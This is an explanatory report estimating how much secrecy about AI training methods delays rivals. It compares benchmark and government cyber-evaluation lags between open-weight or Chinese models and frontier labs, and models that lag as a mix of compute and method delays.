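# How long withholding training methods delays their spread to other AI developers

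## What is being withheld, and how can it spread anyway?

A training method is the set of techniques and know-how that a developer uses to build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Leading companies used to publish much of this. In 2017 researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind most of today's best models, in an open paper, and competitors built on it. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced its newest model in a long report that left out the training method, and other companies have since become more guarded too. They cite competition and safety as reasons. Secrecy can improve safety only if other developers take longer to arrive at the same method than they would with a published paper, and only if somebody uses the extra months.

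A frontier laboratory is a developer whose models are among the most capable at a given time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A follower is a developer whose best model is less capable than those.

### How developers build a large model

Large models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, repeating this an enormous number of times. Nobody programs the model's skills by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

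Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text one word or piece of a word at a time. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's skills and behaviour. Much of it is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has one sentence on each stage. The company pretrained GPT-4 on public and licensed data, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores reflect people's preferences between answers. Most of the ability came from pretraining at that time. GPT-4 did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before the reinforcement learning as after it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly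 from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, experiments or running a model. Better methods achieve more with the same compute, so researchers also use the term effective compute, which means compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If a new technique halves the calculation needed for a given result, a laboratory with the same chips has twice the effective compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), a July 2026 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer using two-year-old methods needs eight times the compute of one whose methods are up to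 date.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, but many have not published their training methods. An expert can still recover some of the techniques by studying the weights. A training method can't run anything by itself, but it can be reused on later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rival who had obtained the core of that technique before its publication would have had no new model to use that day, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The rival would also have needed the chips, data and engineers to use it, so the value of a secret method depends heavily on the resources of whoever obtains it.

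### Which methods are hard to keep secret

RAND's term for what a laboratory might want to protect is "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort them by the stage at which they apply:

- Pretraining and training-time insights include network designs such as the transformer, training algorithms, ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how performance improves with more compute, data and model size.
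- Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback and cheap ways of adapting a finished model to a new purpose. They typically cost little to apply, which puts them within reach of small teams.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. One example is storing its weights at lower numerical precision; another is prompting it to reason step by step.

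Part of the last category concerns running an existing model rather than training one. RAND's definition excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public.

Four properties of an insight affect how well a laboratory can guard it. The first is size. A tuning trick can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, because every engineer who needs the insight for daily work could leak it. The third is the medium, which determines how an outsider might obtain the insight. The same recipe may exist in code, in a design document and in its developers' heads, and each needs a different protection. Some of what developers know is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has fully written down. The fourth is observability, the extent to which outsiders can detect the insight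 from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used a model that reasons at length before it answers could see that idea.

An insight's value to others also depends on its transferability and its shelf life. Transferability is how easily it works in other models, on other chips and for other tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage, which can end when a better technique comes along or another party discovers the same thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks and that others might do so for years, but they do not try to estimate which are which.

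The RAND team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey. Participants in its workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, is compact enough to leak in a chat at a party. The lack of a strong link is the judgement of 20 invited experts, and nobody has measured it, but the example is hard to dispute.

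### The forms that withholding takes

The simplest way to withhold a method is not to write a paper about it. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in the newspaper China Science Daily, describes a study of 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than a billion dollars. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his team found that over half had never taken a leading part in a scientific paper or preprint. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work, so it overstates how much they withhold. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, said in the same article that a drug company can patent what it publishes, but an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but another researcher quoted in the article said nobody paid Google for it.

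A company can also publish a paper but leave out the parts a competitor would need. The GPT-4 report omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, which OpenAI attributed to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models." OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error rate in advance from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the compute. The report includes the general form of the equation and a chart of the fit, but the chart gives compute only relative to GPT-4's. Readers learn that accurate prediction is possible, which is useful, but they still have to work out how to do it.

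In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that the lab had begun vetting papers more strictly. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarised the change as an effort to protect the company's edge. Management delayed some papers for up to six months and blocked others altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The blocked papers included comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad, so not everything held back was a training method. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing.

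The embargo appears to have still been in place in August 2026, when Nolan (2026) discussed it in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* and mentioned no relaxation. Analysts at the data company Zeki told Nolan that the tighter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers who want to publish. If they are right, the embargo weakens secrecy too, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. Staff also named pay, morale and the appeal of shares in rival companies, so it is unclear how much the publication rules contributed to departures. A six-month embargo can delay a competitor by about six months at most, and by less if someone else finds the method sooner.

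A laboratory can also hide part of what its model writes. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to produce a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning in text, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training as a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that "teaches the model how to think productively using its chain of thought". Users could read a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* noted. The company's reasons included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted the competitive reason as OpenAI not wanting others to train their models on the reasoning it had paid to develop. Hiding the text makes that harder, but competitors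 could still see that the approach worked and knew from the announcement which kind of training to try.

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what the outside organisations that test their models publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (relayed in Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, October 2026).

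The safety argument for withholding a method is that it can strengthen every model built with it, including models from less cautious developers, and that nobody can recall it once it is public. Withholding it would give the frontier laboratory and the wider world time to find dangerous abilities and prepare for them before many developers have them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading and restricting broadly useful insights "highly contested" and take no side. We can't tell from the companies' conduct how much they value safety, because competition is a motive in each of the cases above and only OpenAI cited safety, in its explanations for GPT-4 and o1.

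### How a withheld method spreads

A method can reach other developers without its owner's consent by four main routes:

- In independent rediscovery, researchers elsewhere find the method, or an equivalent, without learning it from those who found it first.
- Through staff moves, people carry what they know to a new employer; of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the Zeki data that Nolan reported.
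- In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs; strictly the term refers to a small "student" model learning from a larger "teacher", as *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains, but people also use it for the looser practice of training on a rival's answers.
- Through publication by another laboratory, a method becomes available to everyone as soon as any one of its holders decides to release it.

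Training methods can also be stolen. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites the breach as a warning.

### Capability lag, method lag and secrecy delay

A follower's delay can be measured in three ways. Capability lag is the time from when any model first reaches a level of performance to when a follower's model does. Method lag is the time from when one developer first uses a training method to when another uses it or an equivalent. Secrecy delay is the part of the method lag that would not have occurred if the first developer had published the method immediately.

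In a hypothetical case, a frontier laboratory called Alder first uses a new reinforcement learning method in January. In June it finishes a model that scores 80% on a hard mathematics test, and it publishes nothing about how the model was trained. Birch, a follower, works out an equivalent method and first uses it in November, so the method lag is ten months. Birch has fewer chips and trains more slowly, so its model doesn't reach 80% until the following June, and the capability lag is twelve months.

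If Alder had published in January, Birch's engineers would still have had to reproduce the method, guess at settings the paper omitted and fix what broke. Suppose they had it working by May. The method lag would have been four months instead of ten, so the secrecy delay is six months. Birch would still have taken seven months from first use to finished model, reaching 80% in December, six months after Alder. Four of those six months come from copying the published method, and two from slower training, since Alder took only five months from first use to finished model.

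The secrecy delay does not always delay the finished model. If Birch could not start a full training run until a new data centre opened in January, it might reach 80% the following June whether or not Alder had published. The capability lag would be twelve months either way. The secrecy delay would still be six months, because Birch could have started trying the method on small models in May if Alder had published.

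A company can also match a capability without using the method behind it. A third company, Cedar, collects answers from Alder's model as soon as it goes on sale in June, trains its own model on them and reaches 80% in September. Its capability lag is three months. Its method lag has not ended, because Cedar has never used Alder's method, and its model may struggle if the next test requires skills that Alder's answers did not supply.

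Nobody can observe a secrecy delay directly, because that would require knowing when the method would have spread if it had been published. Method lags are also hard to date, since the first use of a method usually happens inside a company. Capability lags are the easiest to measure because test scores and release dates are public. But release dates can mislead, because developers keep finished models to themselves for months. AI Frontiers noted that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and would not release it for months. If a frontier laboratory holds its models back longer than its followers do, release dates understate the lag.

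## How far behind the leading models are open-weight and Chinese models?

By most estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the frontier. Some analysts who relied on public leaderboards estimated a lag of only a few weeks, while private tests gave lags of up to ten months. These figures measure lags in capability, so they don't show when a follower first used a particular training method.

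The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, chiefly DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models). Open-weight models and Chinese models therefore trail the leading models by nearly the same amount today. The two lags differed until about July 2024, because Chinese open-weight models were well behind Western ones such as Meta's Llama. The leading models are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude series (with names such as Sonnet, Opus, Fable and Mythos) and Google's Gemini. These models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights and sell access.

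### Timing one threshold

The simplest way to measure a lag is to choose a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), such as 70% on a mathematics test, and count the days between the release of the first model to reach it and the release of the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and it reached scores on several benchmarks that no earlier model had reached. The first open-weight model to match several of these scores was DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

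Repeating this for every 5% step on many benchmarks gives a collection of lags. If R1 and o1-preview are the pair at 60%, 65% and 70% on one benchmark, that pair counts only once. A crossing is excluded if an important model was never run on the benchmark and would probably have reached that score earlier, because the crossing is then weak evidence of the true lag.

This method used 17 benchmarks and about 110 usable crossings. For the first half of 2026, it gave a lag of four to six months on the nine public tests and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since then. The results depend on many small judgements about which crossings to keep. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these, and people overruled it in places. Many of the scores from 2023 and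 2024 also came from the developers themselves. The public and private tests have no questions in common, so it is some reassurance that they show the same trend.

### Looking backward and looking forward

The gap between open-weight models and the frontier can be measured backward or forward from a given day. The backward gap is how long ago the frontier was at the level the best open-weight model has reached. The forward gap is how long open-weight developers will take to match the newest frontier model. The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 are both the forward gap in September 2024 and the backward gap in January 2025. On any single day the two gaps usually differ, because the backward gap concerns an older frontier model and the forward gap concerns the newest one.

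Nearly every published figure is backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap can only be forecast until the follower catches up. Averaging only the forward-looking gaps that have already closed gives too short a figure, because it leaves out the thresholds that followers are slowest to reach, which are still open.

The forward-looking gap matters more for safety. If a company finds that its new model can break into computer networks, everyone else needs to know how long they have before a model without safeguards can do it too.

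### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A fixed set of tests works badly for comparing models over several years. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Older tests become too easy to show differences between the best models, and newer ones are so hard that older models score close to zero.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, handles this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. The statistical model behind it comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

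σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, as long as other models were tested on some of the same ones.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of three months, or about seven points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May of that year and found a lag of four months, or eight points. The change is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the first figure averages almost three years and the second covers five months.

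For each date, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last day on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6. It scored above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from 18 November 2025). Going by those scores alone, it was at least five months behind at release. But the scores are uncertain, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 was 148 to 159. Epoch therefore refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the refits.

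That rule favors open-weight models. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Converting the eight-point gap into time also gives a longer lag. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points take roughly seven months, or slightly less. Six months is probably the better reading of the May data, even though the headline figure is four.

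### What the government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI) are government bodies that test models. Both can use tests that no developer has seen.

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, to be about eight months behind the leading models. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and fixed the set of tests before seeing results. It ran the model on rented servers and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. CAISI's statistical model is similar to Epoch's but simpler, with no separate slope. The chance that a model with capability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ). On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

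DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The two sets of results differ mainly in the tests they include. On graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within a few percentage points of the best American models. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% against 79%.

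The British institute, AISI, concentrated on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes two kinds of test. One consists of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out an entire attack alone. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

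The testers then matched each open-weight model to the earlier closed model that performed most like it. The table lists the matches from both institutes, including a later match for Kimi K3.1 Pro from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and two from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Months between | Tester and test |
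|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 8 | CAISI, overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 | AISI, short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 | CAISI, overall |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | CAISI, hacking; AISI, short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 | AISI, simulated networks |
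| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 | AISI, new simulated networks |

AISI's summary figure of four to seven months is the range of these matches for two models on two kinds of test, not a statistical margin of error. Its comparison figure, six to ten months, comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The longer gap on the simulated networks is based on fewer tests, and AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

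Epoch published two further estimates in the autumn of 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index built from hacking benchmarks and found the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found a slightly shorter lag for the same model, which could build complete attacks on its own five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Epoch's second estimate, in *Open-weight models*, put open-weight models about seven months behind at following furniture assembly from photographs, a skill very different from hacking.

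### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The trend depends on the subject and the starting date. The lag grew on the 17 benchmarks between January 2025 and the first half of 2026. It shrank on hacking between 2025 and July 2026, and AISI reported in December that it had "broadly held" since. Both findings can be right, because R1 was unusually close to the frontier on mathematics and science questions, so the lag on such tests was small in early 2025, while hacking skills took longer to reach open-weight models.

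Some observers expect the gap to grow again. Ahmed (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall nine months behind the leading models as chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

A month of lag also covers more progress than it used to. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the length of software task the best models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can complete tasks only about a third as long. When task length doubled every eight months, a model six months behind could complete tasks about 60% as long. So a lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

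### The argument over Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest model a company had promised to make open-weight. Moonshot wrote that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* pointed to the rankings of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. Kimi K3 ranked first there for building the visible part of websites, ahead of both American models, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

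The evidence for this went beyond one leaderboard. Of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, but Fable 5 on only 12. It came third on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. From that result, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 estimated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, using the frontier models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3.

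The same blogger repeated the calculation on Epoch's index, using the first available scores to estimate an ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3. That put the model between GPT-5.3 Codex, from February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about three times its lag on the Artificial Analysis index. Tests of agents (models working through a task in many steps) and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index, which also isn't adjusted for how hard each test is. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included none on hacking or long documents, and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

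The British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, then published joint results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

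The testers called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, while two of the best closed models did so six and seven times. That one success may matter more to a defender than the low success rate, since an attacker can try again.

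The two camps were measuring different things, so I would not average their estimates. Someone choosing a model for everyday programming had good reason to treat Kimi K3 as nearly level with the frontier, but it was months behind in difficult mathematics and hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the overall lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six, and noted that the model's provisional ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A model from a company that had suddenly caught up should have scored well above that trend.

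Press reports often give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models' performance shortfall had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. As scores on a test approach 100%, the good models bunch together, so a difference of a few percent can represent a week's progress or a year's.

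Kimi K3 is also an example of how much the backward and forward gaps can differ. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161 and extended the trend line of Chinese models, which would reach that level on 7 March 2027. In July 2026, the backward gap for the best Chinese model was therefore about five months, while the forward gap to the best American model was forecast at 11 months, with a plausible range of 9 to 14.

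At least for hacking, that forecast now looks too long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In tests AISI reported in December, it performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June and is from the same line as Mythos Preview. The lag was four months, or five if counted to November, when the weights were published. Neither model finished the hardest network, and AISI noted that Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. Still, five months leaves much less time to prepare for an open-weight model than 11 would.

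### What makes the figures too low or too high

Developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it equally good at the work the test is supposed to represent. The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers do more of this. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench, a private test. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says that results on public indexes directly affect Z.ai's share price, which gives the company a motive to train for them. It also says that companies throughout the industry commonly buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind, so American models' scores are probably somewhat inflated too.

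The private tests also have problems, which tend to make open-weight models look worse. To avoid sending their questions to the developer of the model under test, owners of private tests often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. A faulty set-up there can weaken a model's answers without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running the weights itself. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and closed models were given ARC-AGI questions in earlier rounds of testing, which may have raised the closed models' scores. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and expects that its results slightly understate their abilities.

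The private tests also focus more on abstract reasoning than the public ones, so some of the difference between a five-month lag and a nine-month lag may come from the subject matter. I still think the private figures are closer to the truth for difficult work, because their known flaws look smaller than the distortion from DeepSeek choosing its own tests. Those tests implied a two-month lag for a model that CAISI placed eight months behind.

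Release dates introduce a different error. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equal model in September and releases it within the week. The release dates are five months apart, but the Chinese company was eight months behind.

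Outsiders seldom learn the earlier date. Mythos Preview is an exception, because Anthropic disclosed that its employees could use a version starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that day would lengthen the 11-month forecast to more than 12 months. scaling01 guessed that American companies' more thorough safety testing generally adds about a month to the lag. Adding one to three months seems reasonable to me, but that is little more than a guess, and it applies only if the followers really do release that quickly.

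If OpenAI has an unreleased model far better than anything on sale, the forward-looking gap is longer than outsiders believe. The backward-looking gap stays the same, because it depends only on when the frontier passed the level that the follower has now reached. This is why Mythos Preview did not affect the estimated five-month lag for Kimi K3. The backward-looking gap can therefore be small even when a frontier laboratory's private models are far ahead.

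### Why a capability lag says little about methods

Even an exact measure of Kimi K3's capability lag would not show whether Moonshot lacked Anthropic's methods or only its chips. A few observers have assessed the stages of training separately. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated, as thezvi reported, that the quality of Kimi K3's pretraining was about eight months behind and that its post-training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. Such estimates are more informative about secrecy, but they still measure the results of each stage, not the methods used. A company with too little compute can use a brand-new method and still only match the leading results of eight months earlier.

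Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and added only more post-training, according to Interconnects. GLM-5.3 scored much higher, which the company credited to more practice tasks and more compute spent on them. If that account is complete, Z.ai narrowed its gap with the leading models without learning a new method from anyone else.

### How far the leading American laboratories trail one another

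The lead among American companies has often changed hands within weeks. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took the lead from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI retook it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google regained it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026 and lost it to GPT-5.4 Pro two weeks later. The margins were between 0.3 and 3.5 points, well within the uncertainty of the index, so it is more accurate to call the two companies roughly level for most of that winter than to rank them.

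Some American developers were further back. Meta's Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026 with an ECI of 155.1, about the level Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months before. In July, thezvi placed Kimi K3 ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX on the same index, but about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison with Google is uncertain because Epoch had scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 in May, a point above Kimi K3's provisional score.

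By October Google had closed most of its gap with the leaders. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first. These companies keep their methods from one another as well as from Chinese developers, yet the lags between the best of them have mostly been shorter than the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail them. They also have far more computing power than their Chinese competitors.

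## How much of the gap comes from secrecy, and how much from computing power?

Computing power probably accounts for more of the gap than secrecy does. The short lags among the leading American laboratories, despite their secrecy, suggest this. The comparison with Chinese followers is imperfect, because each American company also invents methods that the others lack, so the advantages they get from secrecy partly offset each other.

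More compute doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI judged that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

### Followers with a tenth of the compute

Ho wrote mainly about companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. A new technique narrows such a gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps its rival. If both become three times as efficient, the rival still has ten times the effective compute.

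Ho doubted that the poorer companies would invent better methods faster. A shortage of chips does encourage efficiency, and DeepSeek has found some notable ways to use less compute. But AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. The richer companies also pay more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

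Ho thinks copying the leaders' methods doesn't close the gap either. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially those that publish. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research. Ho guessed that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

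The spending on experiments is the most concrete of these points, but it is ambiguous evidence about secrecy. Followers would also need many experiments to rediscover methods that the leaders had successfully hidden.

### Converting compute and methods into months

Effective compute puts both handicaps on the same scale. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods make training three times as efficient each year and that training compute grows fivefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year.

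Take a follower that has the same methods as the leader but always has a tenth of the compute. It reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown tenfold, which takes

ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

Now suppose the follower has as much compute as the leader but gets every method six months late. Methods improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, in six months. Effective compute grows by that factor in

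ln 1.73 / ln 15 ≈ 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months.

The follower loses less than six months because its compute keeps growing while it waits, and compute accounts for more than half of the total growth.

In general, let methods improve m-fold and compute grow c-fold a year. A follower with 1/k of the leader's compute that gets each method d years late has a capability lag, in years, of

L = (ln k + d ln m) / ln(mc).

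A follower that has less computing power and gets new methods late is 12.6 months behind, and the late methods account for about a fifth of that gap. Secrecy itself accounts for less, because the follower would have needed some time to copy even a published method. If publication would have cut the method lag from six months to three, secrecy adds 1.2 months to the gap.

The growth rate of compute changes the lag from secrecy and the lag from limited compute by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the split between them. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer would have to get them 25 months late to fall as far behind as it would with a tenfold shortage of compute.

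### Checking the growth rates

Several estimates support the threefold figure. The eight-month halving time that RAND cites, equivalent to 2.8-fold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found about threefold a year from the falling price of running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper chips. That rate is for running models rather than training them, so its agreement with the training estimates may be partly luck. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

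Other estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, put the rate at 1.6-fold when the data and the model's size stay fixed. In February 2026 Ho guessed tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, counting post-training and better data, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest estimate, 60-fold, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. MIRI tracked the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. That measure is close to what a follower wants to know, but Ho warned that such trend lines often rest on a handful of models.

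The table applies these rates to the same follower, with compute still growing fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from methods | Lag from a tenth of the compute | Lag from methods six months late | Late methods' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 13.3 months | 1.4 months | 9% |
| 3-fold | 10.2 months | 2.4 months | 19% |
| 10-fold | 7.1 months | 3.5 months | 33% |
| 60-fold | 4.8 months | 4.3 months | 47% |

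Some forecasters directly estimate the share of AI progress that comes from better methods and data. Eli collected figures from 35% to 55% in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. In the formula, this share is also the fraction of a method delay that adds to the capability lag, so methods that arrive six months late would add 2.1 to 3.3 months to the lag.

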